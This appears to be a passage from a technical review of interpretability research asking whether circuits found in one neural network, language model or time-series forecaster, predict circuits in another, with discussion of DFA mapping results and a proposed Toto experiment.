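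Xu studied one training run of each of the three models. The runs differ in seed as well as in architecture or data, so some of the differences might also appear between two seeds of Pythia 1B. Xu has published the code, which makes this easier to check for models that have been trained with other seeds.

The available direct measurements of circuit overlap between families are not reliable. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report substantial overlap between GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Their method leaves out attention heads, which perform most of the computation in the circuits described above. The paper also gives conflicting ranges for the overlap and describes a four-hour exhaustive search of GPT-2 small, although trying every combination of the model's parts would be impossible. It reports patterns at the divisors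 of 113, which is prime and so has no divisors except 1 and itself. The reported overlaps should not count as evidence until someone reproduces them.

### Separating the task from the model

Xu's models differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) used a more controlled design, with two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and two programming languages, Python and Rust. Results that are the same in both models probably come from the task or the language, while results that are the same in both languages but differ between the models come from something about the models.

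The study covered 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that use it normally and others that contain its keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. For a loop, let $A$ be the set of MLP neurons active in all the prompts with a real loop, and $B$ the set active in all those where "for" appears elsewhere. The concept fraction

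$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

is the share of the loop's neurons that respond to the construct rather than the keyword. Wilam calls these sets circuits, but they contain no connections and no attention heads, so they are closer to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Largely the same constructs had a high concept fraction in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For six Python keywords, Qwen had many active neurons by layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

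Wilam concludes that the task determines what a model represents, while the model determines where and how. The first claim needs some caution because a keyword's concept fraction depends strongly on how ambiguous the keyword is. Both models received the same prompts, so their results could agree somewhat even if the models had not learned very similar things. Some differences in where and how may come from the measurement, which used the same threshold in every layer of both models and counted a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5 or below -0.5. If DeepSeek's early layers produce smaller outputs than Qwen's, they would look empty even if they represented the same constructs.

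This design would suit forecasters well. One could give Toto and TimesFM both hourly and half-hourly series and measure the same properties in all four combinations of model and sampling rate. Yang and colleagues' probes already suggest a similar split, since most of their nine forecasters represented the slope of a trend but responded to it very differently.

### What the results predict for forecasters

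If forecasting models behave like language models, retraining Toto with a new seed should produce copying heads at about the same point in training. The heads would have different numbers and might be in different layers. Fine-tuning or further training could also move the copying to another head without changing the forecasts, so anyone who relies on a particular head should test it again after each update.

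Within a family such as Chronos, the mechanism in a small model should be a good first guess for the mechanism in a large one, though the large model will probably have additional components. The guess needs testing, especially for the late layers, where Wiliński and colleagues found that activations differ most between sizes.

The effects of ablating any single group of heads will probably differ across families. Suppose ablating the copying heads ruins the daily cycle in Toto's forecasts but hardly affects TimesFM's. Before concluding that TimesFM does not copy, a researcher would have to ablate its copying heads together with any likely backups, as in Xu's combined test on Pythia. Choosing heads only by where they attend would also be risky. In Chronos-Bolt, Bao and colleagues found several sharply focused heads that attended to a special token containing no data, much like the heads that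 Xu's screen wrongly picked out in Pythia.

The five forecasters that Bao and colleagues studied are close in size to Pythia-160M, so the analogy is reasonable in that respect. It is much weaker for tokenization. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer, and Xu chose prompts in which every word is a single token in all three models. Forecasters are harder to match because they cut the same series into tokens of different lengths.

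Forecasters also vary more in their training objectives than the language models in these studies, which all learned to predict the next token. If Zhang and Gilpin are right that the objective affects whether a forecaster copies, two forecasters may use different mechanisms even where two language models would share one.

Chronos and TimesFM 2.5, for example, differ from each other in tokens, layout and objective, so they probably share less circuitry than the language models do. The language-model results are a better guide to Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3, which are similar in all three respects. If those two forecast a daily cycle by different mechanisms, differences in tokenization would be an unlikely explanation.

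## Why does a shared architecture not guarantee a shared mechanism?

Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 are similar in design but could forecast a daily cycle in different ways. An architecture limits which computations a network can perform, and training finds one of the many sets of weights that fit the data. Which set it finds depends on the random starting point, the data and the objective. Even a small design choice, such as patch length, can change which component does a particular job.

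### Reordered heads and different algorithms

Some differences between networks are only differences in labeling, such as the order of the heads in a layer, which never affects the forecast. Toto 1.0 has 12 layers with 479,001,600 possible head orders in each, so it has about $10^{104}$ equivalent sets of weights. A researcher who matched heads by what they do would find the same circuit in all of them.

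Training can also produce networks that differ more deeply. The standard example is modular addition, which works like a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Small transformers trained on such sums place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $ka$, where $k$ is a constant. Neel Nanda and colleagues found networks that multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point at angle $k(a+b)$. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

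$$\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

which is highest for the correct sum. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports that similar networks often learn another one, the pizza algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out its steps:

1. Place both numbers on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. For 8 and 6, the average lies in the direction of 7, slightly inside the circle.
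3. Double the angle in the MLP block. Twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock.
4. Score each possible answer by how well it matches this direction.

The resulting score is

$$|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, it is about 0.87 for 8 and 6. It is 0 for 8 and 2 because they are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock face and has no direction to double. Networks use several values of $k$, which helps with pairs that nearly cancel at one of them. The clock algorithm's scores have no such factor. Reordering heads leaves every score unchanged, so it could not turn one kind of network into the other.

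The networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* were similar but not identical in design. The algorithm they used changed sharply with width and attention strength, and many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five models that had the architecture of GPT-2 small and differed only in their random seed. They tested these models and the original GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. For each set of attention heads, they copied in the activations from a run on another sentence and counted how often the answer changed accordingly. They defined the circuit's size as the number of heads in the smallest set that reached a required success rate. All six models completed at least 98.9% of the sentences correctly, including GPT-2 small, which had nearly failed in Xu's test. When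 the required success rate was 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

This difference is smaller than it sounds. At a lower required rate, all five models needed two heads, so in some of them the best pair probably just missed 95%. In another model, the number of heads needed rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. The number can therefore change even when the model works in much the same way. The algorithms for modular addition are better evidence of different mechanisms, although they come from much simpler networks.

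### How tokenization moves work between components

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested whether tokenization affects what attention and MLP blocks do. Most of their experiments used PatchTST, a small transformer that cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 values. They trained a separate model on each of eight datasets covering electricity use, electrical transformer temperatures, weather, traffic and exchange rates.

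Fifteen probing tasks covered properties of a token or its relation to other tokens. Eight concerned the values inside a patch, such as whether they rise. Four concerned position or other patches, and in the other three the probe predicted a number instead of a category. Probes on an additional control task with random labels stayed near chance.

A linear probe can read some properties of a patch before the first layer. PatchTST turns each patch into a vector with a linear map, so a linear probe could already tell with 95% to almost 100% accuracy whether a patch rises. Other properties, such as volatility, are not linearly readable at that stage. For example, the two-value patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally volatile, while (0, 0) is flat. Any weighted sum that gives the first patch a score of 5 gives the second −5 and the flat one 0, so it can't separate the volatile patches from the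 flat one. Separating them takes a nonlinear step, such as taking the absolute value of the difference between the two values, which an MLP block can easily compute.

The main results therefore use three properties that need such a step: a patch's variance, the average squared change from one value to the next, and how evenly its power is spread over frequencies. The probe had to place each patch in the correct quarter of the dataset, so chance was 25%. Kim and Kim measured how much each component improved the probe's accuracy:

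$$\Delta_{\text{attn}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{after attention}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MLP}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{after MLP}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{after attention}}$$

The table gives the gains in the first layer in percentage points, averaged over the three properties and eight datasets.

| Model | Contents of one token | Attention's gain | MLP block's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
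| PatchTST | 16 values | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| PatchTST, attention removed after training | 16 values | 0 | 27.4 |
| PatchTST, trained without attention | 16 values | 0 | 28.8 |
| PatchTST with single-value tokens | 1 value | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| iTransformer | A variable's whole history | 13.8 | 5.5 |

In the standard PatchTST, the MLP block's average gain was 3.2 times attention's. Its gain was larger on every dataset, though only 1.3 times as large on weather data. These gains reflect information that was already present becoming easier to read linearly, because a probe with a hidden layer could already read the three properties from the patch vectors with 91% to 99% accuracy on the four datasets tested. A linear probe is still a sensible choice because PatchTST's output layer is also linear and needs information it can read linearly.

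The most informative comparison changes only the tokens. With one value per token, the MLP block's gain fell by 89%, and attention's gain became larger than the MLP block's on six of the eight datasets. With two values per token, the MLP block's gain returned to between 13 and 31 points on the four datasets tested. An MLP block processes one token at a time, and it can't compute variance or change from a single value. Attention could still gather several values into one token for the MLP block to use, so the small gain was not inevitable.

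The probing task changed along with the token size, which weakens the comparison between one-value and two-value tokens. With one-value tokens, the probe had to describe stretches of 16 values from the average of 16 token vectors. With two-value tokens, it only had to describe the two values in each token. The MLP block's gain may have returned partly because the task became easier.

Kim and Kim also tested whether the forecasts depend on these components. In a patching experiment, they shuffled 16-value chunks of the input and then restored the original output of one first-layer component. Restoring attention's output helped very little on the four datasets where attention's probing gain was near zero, and helped more on the other four. Restoring the MLP block's output usually helped even more, but that comparison is unfair because the MLP block had computed this output from attention's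 original output.

Removing attention from trained models raised the forecast error by 14.4% on average. When PatchTST was trained without attention from the start, its error was 2.0% higher than the full model's, and at most 5.4% higher on any dataset. A model can therefore rely on attention even though the same architecture could have learned to forecast nearly as well without it.

For single-value tokens, the shift seen in the probes does not appear in the forecasts. On hourly transformer data, removing the MLP blocks raised the error by 41.4%, while removing attention raised it by only 5.8%, even though attention had the larger probing gain. The MLP blocks must therefore do something important that the three properties don't capture. The experiment shows that tokenization changes where certain properties become readable, but it doesn't show that tokenization moves the whole forecasting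 mechanism from one component to another.

The comparison with iTransformer is less controlled because that model also has a different input length, and its attention mixes variables instead of moments in time. Results from removing components still support a difference between the models. On average, removing attention hurt performance 0.45 times as much as removing the MLP blocks in PatchTST, but 1.32 times as much in iTransformer.

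These supervised models each learned from one dataset, and Kim and Kim leave pretrained forecasters to future work. If the pattern holds for pretrained models, TimesFM could compute the volatility of a patch in its first MLP block, while Chronos would first need attention to combine several hours. A volatility circuit found in one would then be a poor guide to the other. Tokenization can't be the only factor, however, because Chronos-Bolt also uses patches but tolerated losing half its MLP blocks.

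### What a different starting point changes

Two models with the same tokens and layers may still have different training data or objectives. Suppose demand in a certain hour will be either 20 or 80 megawatts, with equal probability. A model that minimizes squared error should forecast 50, which a head could produce by averaging past days. A model that predicts a probability for each value should assign one half to 20 and one half to 80, and copying one past day at random gives a sample from that forecast. Zhang and Gilpin propose this kind of difference between TimesFM and Chronos, but those models also differ in tokens and layout.

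In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture, data and objective the same and changed only the starting weights. They turned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers, into a forecaster by giving it series rounded to 1,024 levels. One version started from the weights Qwen had learned from text, and the other from random weights.

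The model initialized with the language model's weights had much lower error early in training. After 128 training steps, its CRPS for the next value was 49.5, compared with 151.8 for the randomly initialized model. By step 4,096, the two had similar errors.

They still represented series differently. Roger and colleagues measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the variation:

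$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$. Averaged over layers, it fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps in the model that started from random weights. In the other model, it declined from about 50 to 27. When the input was a sine wave, two directions captured 72% to 73% of the variance in three layers of the random-start model, but only 25% to 41% in the same layers of the language-start model.

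The models' representations in a middle layer were similar by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which was between 0.855 and 0.988 on five synthetic series. The models can still differ in rank because CKA gives little weight to directions with small variance, where the language-start model may keep much of its extra structure. Roger and colleagues used one random seed, so a second random start is needed to show how much of the difference comes from language pretraining.

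Neither measure identifies the heads that produce the forecasts. The closest evidence comes from a version in which Roger and colleagues froze the language model's layers and trained only the input and output layers, and they call this evidence preliminary. Ablating head 4 and the MLP block of layer 1 together damaged forecasts of periodic series by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the original language model, these components mattered most for text with repetitive structure. Because its layers were frozen, the forecasting model had to use components the language model already had, so the language model's weights largely determined its circuit.

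### Several circuits can explain one model

Even in a single model, two careful analyses can find different circuits. Suppose heads A and B both copy yesterday's demand, and the later layers need only one copy. A circuit with only one of these heads would still reproduce the daily cycle, so two circuits could both be faithful but share no copying head. Ablating either head alone would do no damage, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time might conclude that neither copies.

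In that example, both heads are always active. In self-repair, a component changes its output after an ablation in a way that makes up for the loss. The two cases look alike in a test that removes one head, but the other head changes its output only in self-repair.

When Kim and Kim removed attention from a trained PatchTST, the MLP block's probing gain rose from 20.4 to 27.4 points, although its weights had not changed. This resembles self-repair, but the gain may have risen only because the probe's accuracy was lower before the MLP block. On one of the transformer datasets, accuracy rose from 50.6% before the block to 76.7% after it in the intact model, and from 37.1% to 75.9% without attention. The forecasts were not repaired either, since their error rose by 14.4% on average.

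Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough for them to list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

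They tried both of the usual approaches to finding an explanation:

- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that gave the right answer by themselves. Many did so perfectly, and each of these circuits had several valid interpretations.
- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps when they changed the activations. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places.

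A perfect score therefore did not show that an explanation was the only one. So a researcher testing transfer could find circuit A in Toto and circuit B in TimesFM even though both models contain both circuits, and the mismatch would come from the search.

Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks and counted circuits of any size. Looking only for the smallest circuit can remove much of the ambiguity. In each of five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed, He and colleagues found that no single head met the lower success rate and that exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads did. Each model therefore had only one smallest sufficient set, though larger circuits may work without that pair.

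Internal measurements can also distinguish between networks that produce the same outputs. He et al. built a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any, and proved that the two give identical outputs for the same inputs after a certain delay, so no number of tests on those outputs could tell them apart. Recording one unit in the middle favoured the right network at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Méloux et al. suggest that researchers could also accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do or allows them to control it, without requiring the explanation to be unique. By that standard, knowing either of two redundant copying circuits would be enough to predict the forecast, but someone who wanted to stop the copying would need to know about both.

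### Do easy benchmarks need much machinery?

A model can score well on an easy benchmark without a mechanism that harder data would require. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) argues this about the eight datasets that Kim and Kim also used. He wanted to explain why very simple linear models often forecast these series as well as transformers do.

He trained a PatchTST with a single layer and vectors of only 16 to 128 numbers. On the seven datasets with published results for a three-layer version, its errors were close to those results, averaging about 3.5% higher and reaching 16% higher in the worst case. He describes the remaining gap as about 2%, which slightly understates it.

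Yıldırim then looked for superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Language models appear to do this extensively. If PatchTST did too, a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary should separate more of the features and preserve the forecasts better. He replaced the MLP block's hidden activations with reconstructions from dictionaries of different sizes, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. The forecast errors differed by an average of only 0.214%.

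This test is weak on some datasets, where even a poor reconstruction might have done little harm. In 14 of the 32 settings, removing the MLP block altogether raised the error by less than 7%, and in three others it lowered the error. Electricity data gives a stronger test. When forecasting 96 steps ahead, removing the MLP block raised the error by 131%, but reconstruction with the smallest dictionary raised it by only 3.3%, and with the largest by 2.9%. This is good evidence that this MLP block needs few features.

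Another experiment is less convincing. Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active features by five, and the forecasts moved by an average of 0.031 times each series' standard deviation, which he considers minimal. On the same electricity task, however, the forecasts moved by 0.045, about a fifth of the model's average error of 0.226. Without a comparison, such as changing ten random features, it is hard to say whether this is small.

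Yıldırım concludes that the benchmarks may not require the rich combinations of features that make transformers useful for language. Kim and Kim reply that a network without superposition may still compute nonlinear features, and note that removing the MLP block made Yıldırım's forecasts worse in most settings. Both claims can be true, because an MLP block could compute a few nonlinear quantities, such as a patch's variance, and still have more than enough dimensions to store them separately.

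Kim and Kim's results support part of Yıldırım's conclusion, since PatchTST lost little accuracy when trained on these datasets without attention. A model can forecast them well without a copying head, so two equally accurate models could differ in whether they have one. But an easy dataset might also have one obvious solution that every model finds, such as repeating the last cycle, so low difficulty alone does not predict whether mechanisms will differ.

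The argument also applies less directly to pretrained forecasters, because they learn from far more varied series. Chronos might learn context parroting because some of its training data requires it, and then use it on an easy benchmark where a simpler procedure would be enough.

### The case for convergence

One might expect models that learn from the same world to arrive at similar solutions. Huh and colleagues argued a broad version of this in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Roger and colleagues summarize it as the claim that sufficiently large models converge on a shared statistical structure of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

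Roger and colleagues ran passages of ordinary text through Qwen before it had seen any forecasting data. They trained one linear map to turn the activations for each passage into a series of 512 values that resembled any of 10,000 real time series. The closest matches to the 1,920 resulting series included 686 different real series. That number fell to 54 when they used a Qwen model with random weights, and to four when they gave the trained model random tokens.

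The resemblance was moderate, though. On new passages, the average squared distance to the closest of 10,000 candidates was 0.72, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 for two series with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The experiment suggests that text and time series share some patterns, such as trends and sudden shifts, but it does not show that a language model and a forecaster process them with the same circuit.

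Modular addition provides stronger evidence, because researchers know the algorithms involved. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 is 10. In the networks, clusters of neurons serve as the remainders. In one cluster of a pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. This cluster narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and several clusters together identify the right one.

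The two networks can therefore share a mechanism at one level of description and differ at a more detailed one. Which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Knowing that both networks combine several partial answers helps explain why both succeed, but it isn't enough to predict that a pizza network's scores will weaken when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

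Convergence among forecasting models is most plausible for patterns that are common in every training collection and cause large errors when missed, such as daily and weekly cycles. Models trained by different companies may well all learn to repeat the last cycle, though some might use a fixed lag and others context parroting.

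## Can a circuit in one model be used to predict the circuit in another?

A circuit in one model can be used to some extent to predict the circuit in another, at least in language models. Researchers have used importance scores from a small Llama model to find useful components in a larger one. The same method works much worse for other pairs of models, and part of its success does not depend on the small model. Nobody has reported trying it on forecasting models.

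A head's number in one model does not identify the corresponding head in another, so predicting one model's circuit from another's requires a way to map components between them. *LEMON* (2026) gives another example of this mismatch, an attention signal associated with made-up answers that appears in different heads in two language models. In April 2026, Shao and colleagues proposed learning the mapping with a method called Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA).

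### How the method works

DFA needs a clean and a corrupted version of each input. It keeps the weights of both models fixed and trains only a matrix $W$:

1. Score every attention head and MLP block in the small model. If component $i$ has output $a_i$ on the clean input and $a'_i$ on the corrupted one, its score is

$$s_i = (a_i - a'_i)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

   where $m$ is performance on the task. This estimates how much performance depends on that component alone, without a separate patching run for each one.

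2. Multiply the scores by $W$ to get a score for every component of the large model: $\hat s = sW$.

3. Turn each predicted score into a mask between 0 and 1: $g_j = 1/(1+e^{-\hat s_j})$.

4. Run the large model on the corrupted input, but mix some of each component's clean output back in:

$$\tilde a_j = g_j\,a_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-g_j)\,a_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

5. Adjust $W$ to reduce the loss

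$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{mixed}}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

The KL divergence is $\sum_x P_{\text{clean}}(x)\log\big(P_{\text{clean}}(x)/P_{\text{mixed}}(x)\big)$, summed over possible next tokens. It is 0 when the mixed run gives the same probabilities as the clean run. The second term penalizes the average mask, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, $W$ could match the clean run perfectly by opening every mask.

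After training, the researcher ranks the large model's components by $\hat s$ and tests the ranking with CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The ranking does not include the connections between components. When $W$ maps Llama-3 1B, which has 528 components, to Llama-3 3B, which has 700, it has 369,600 entries.

### A worked case

Suppose the small model has two components with scores of 2 and 1, and the large model has three components. Partway through training, the matrix might be

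$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.5 & 0.5\\ -1 & 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The predicted scores are then $(3, -2, 1.5)$ and the masks are 0.95, 0.12 and 0.82. If the first component's output is 10 on the clean input and 4 on the corrupted one, the model receives $0.95\times10 + 0.05\times4$, or 9.7.

Suppose the clean run gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, while the mixed run gives 70% and 30%. The KL divergence is 0.026. The average mask is 0.63, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss is 0.089. Most of the loss comes from the open masks, and further training would tend to close some of them without changing the answer.

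Swapping the small model's two scores changes the first two masks to 0.50 and 0.62. The third stays at 0.82 because both rows of $W$ give that component the same weight. If the task depends mainly on the third component, the prediction will be good even if the small model's scores are wrong.

### Results from Llama-3 1B to 3B

Shao and colleagues used six tasks: the sentences about John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, two-digit addition, two-digit subtraction, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC). They trained $W$ on the test task, on a closely related task, or on all the tasks except the test task. For comparison, they also scored the large model's components directly. The table shows CPR for the attribution method they emphasize, which averages the gradient over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. An untrained random matrix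 scored 0.25 on every task.

| Task | Direct attribution | $W$ trained on same task | On related task | On all other tasks | Scrambled source scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.28 | 0.35 | – | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.41 | – | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
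| ARC-Challenge | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

A mapping trained on other tasks finds better circuits on average than direct attribution on the large model, but the advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where direct attribution does no better than chance. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averages 0.44 and the mapping 0.41.

Beating direct attribution on arithmetic is weak evidence of success because better search methods exist. In the related Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues measured a CPR of 0.39 on arithmetic with a method that scores single components or parts of them, and 0.99 with one that scores connections. Direct attribution is one search method among several, although Shao and colleagues label it an upper bound. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), researchers improved direct searches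 by combining methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

A CPR of 0.44 is also compatible with a very large circuit. On Mueller and colleagues' grid of circuit sizes, a ranking would score 0.44 if its top 20% of components recovered none of the performance and its top 50% recovered just under half.

### How new is the left-out task?

A task left out of training can still closely resemble the tasks that remain. When Shao and colleagues left out addition, more than half of the 30,880 training examples were subtraction problems. When they left out either ARC set, the other stayed in the training data, and the colour questions have the same four-choice format as ARC. Only the task with sentences about John and Mary has no close match among the others, and the mapping scored 0.31 on it.

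The amount of training data also differed. For multiple choice, $W$ was trained on either 110 examples from the same task or 65,170 from the other tasks, which may be why training on the other tasks appeared to work better. The amount of data can't explain the result for addition, where training on 34,400 addition examples gave only 0.29 and training on slightly fewer examples from other tasks gave 0.51.

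Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when training and test tasks were the same, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on tasks left out of training. The more flexible mapping probably learned masks that suited its training tasks rather than a general correspondence between the models.

### How much comes from the small model?

To test whether the small model's scores matter, Shao and colleagues trained $W$ normally and then shuffled the scores among the small model's components. The average CPR fell to 0.30, so the scores matter for this pair of models. But on ARC-Easy, the CPR with shuffled scores was still 0.40, a gain over chance about two thirds as large as with the unshuffled scores. As with the third component in the worked case, $W$ must have given high scores to some useful components regardless of the source scores.

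The problem is worse in Qwen2.5. On multiple choice, when $W$ was trained on the other tasks, shuffled scores beat the real ones in all nine combinations of model pair and attribution method, in one case by 0.60 to 0.34. The test set has only 50 questions, so some of these differences are noise, but the results don't support the idea that the small model's circuit guided the prediction.

Two other controls did worse than the real mapping from Llama-3 1B to 3B. Shuffling the columns of $W$ gave scores between 0.25 and 0.30, and a fixed rule that matched layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task. The rule matches layers rather than individual heads, so its low score does not show that corresponding heads are at different depths.

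The missing control is a mask learned directly on the large model, without using a small model. Mueller and colleagues tested learned masks over connections within single models. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, this method had the highest CPR on multiple choice, at 1.17, but it needed too much memory to run on larger models. A mask over 700 components would need far less memory and only 700 learned numbers. If it did as well as DFA with the same training examples, that would show that using the small model doesn't improve the result.

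Training and testing also treat components outside the circuit differently. In training, a component with a mask of 0 still runs and can use restored outputs from earlier layers. Restoring a few early components might therefore repair the whole answer through components that $W$ leaves out. In testing, CPR replaces the outputs of everything outside the circuit.

Training $W$ still requires clean and corrupted runs of the large model on thousands of examples, so DFA saves effort only if researchers reuse the same $W$ for many later tasks.

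### Larger gaps and other families

The next table gives averages for left-out tasks with the same attribution method. Shao and colleagues report recovery as the mapping's CPR divided by direct attribution's CPR. A useless ranking scores 0.25, so this ratio is well above zero even when the mapping is useless. In one Qwen test on the sentences about John and Mary, the random matrix, the mapping and direct attribution all scored 0.25, and the reported recovery was 100.2%.

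*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a ratio that avoids this by measuring from a random reference. Applied to CPR, it is

$$R = \frac{\text{CPR}_{\text{mapped}} - \text{CPR}_{\text{random}}}{\text{CPR}_{\text{direct}} - \text{CPR}_{\text{random}}}$$

The last two columns compare the ratios, calculated here from the rounded averages.

| Models | Direct attribution | Mapping | Simple ratio | $R$ |
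|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 116% | 146% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 63% | 44% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 35% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 36% | 8% |

For Qwen, the mapping recovers almost nothing beyond chance. For Llama, the mapping from the 1B model scores about the same on the 8B model as on the 3B model, although Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the size gap grows. Recovery is lower on the 8B model because direct attribution works much better there. That improvement also counts against their suggestion that the mapping can beat direct attribution because attribution is cleaner in smaller models.

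The mapping fails most clearly in GPT-2. GPT-2 small does well on only one of the six tasks, the sentences about John and Mary, with 92% accuracy in Mueller and colleagues' tests. On this task, direct attribution in GPT-2 medium had a CPR of 1.42, while the mapping from GPT-2 small scored 0.22 when trained on the same task and 0.25 when trained on the others. Models of the same family and neighbouring sizes can therefore have good circuits that this method fails to map from one model to the other.

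### A proposed test between two sizes of Toto

The design below is a proposal, and nobody has reported results from it. It would start with two neighbouring sizes of Toto 2.0, because Khwaja and colleagues used the same recipe to train all five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and released the weights.

The behaviour would be to repeat a daily cycle in readings taken every 15 minutes. A day has 96 values, which fill exactly three of Toto's 32-value patches. A history of 480 values covers five days in 15 patches. To forecast the next day, the model could copy each patch from three patches earlier without rearranging its values.

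If the daily pattern consists of patches A, B and C, the clean series repeats A B C and the corrupted series repeats B C A, an eight-hour shift. Both would receive the same random noise, as in the pairs that Yang and colleagues built. The two series contain the same daily pattern in the same-sized pieces, but the right forecasts differ. With $d$ as the difference between the two noise-free futures, after subtracting its mean, performance could be

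$$m = \frac{\langle \hat y, d\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

The gap in $m$ between the clean and corrupted forecasts is then the response that Yang and colleagues measure, before they adjust it for what a good forecaster could achieve. The same gap is also the denominator of faithfulness. If it is close to zero, the model isn't following the cycle and there is no circuit to transfer, so checking the gap should come first.

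The components would be all attention heads and MLP blocks, including the heads that attend across series. The smaller Toto models may have few enough components that a researcher could patch each one separately instead of using the gradient estimate.

The loss needs to change because Toto outputs nine quantiles instead of probabilities for tokens. One option replaces the KL divergence with the average distance between the clean quantiles $Q$ and the mixed quantiles $\tilde Q$:

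$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{9H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{9}\frac{|Q_{q,h}-\tilde Q_{q,h}|}{c} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

Here $H$ is 96 and $c$ is the usual spread of the series. The researcher should also run the large model on the clean series and mix in stored outputs from the corrupted series. A mask of 0 would then replace a component's output completely, as in the faithfulness test.

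$W$ would be trained on other behaviours, such as continuing a trend, returning to the average after a jump, and holding a new level. Training should exclude all cycles, because a weekly cycle would be closely related to a daily one, as subtraction is to addition. Scoring each behaviour on many separate batches of series would provide more varied training examples.

### Controls and held-out data

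Five comparisons would help to separate transfer from other explanations:

- A mask learned directly on the large model, from the same series and with the same number of training steps. The mapping has to beat this on cycles for the small model's scores to be useful.
- At least 100 shuffles of the small model's scores, within each layer and component type. A single shuffle could do well or badly by luck.
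- The small model's scores for trends instead of cycles. If these predict the cycle circuit equally well, the mapping has found generally important components.
- Random sets of the same size from the same layers, chosen from outside the predicted circuit.
- The best available direct search of the large model, including one that scores connections.

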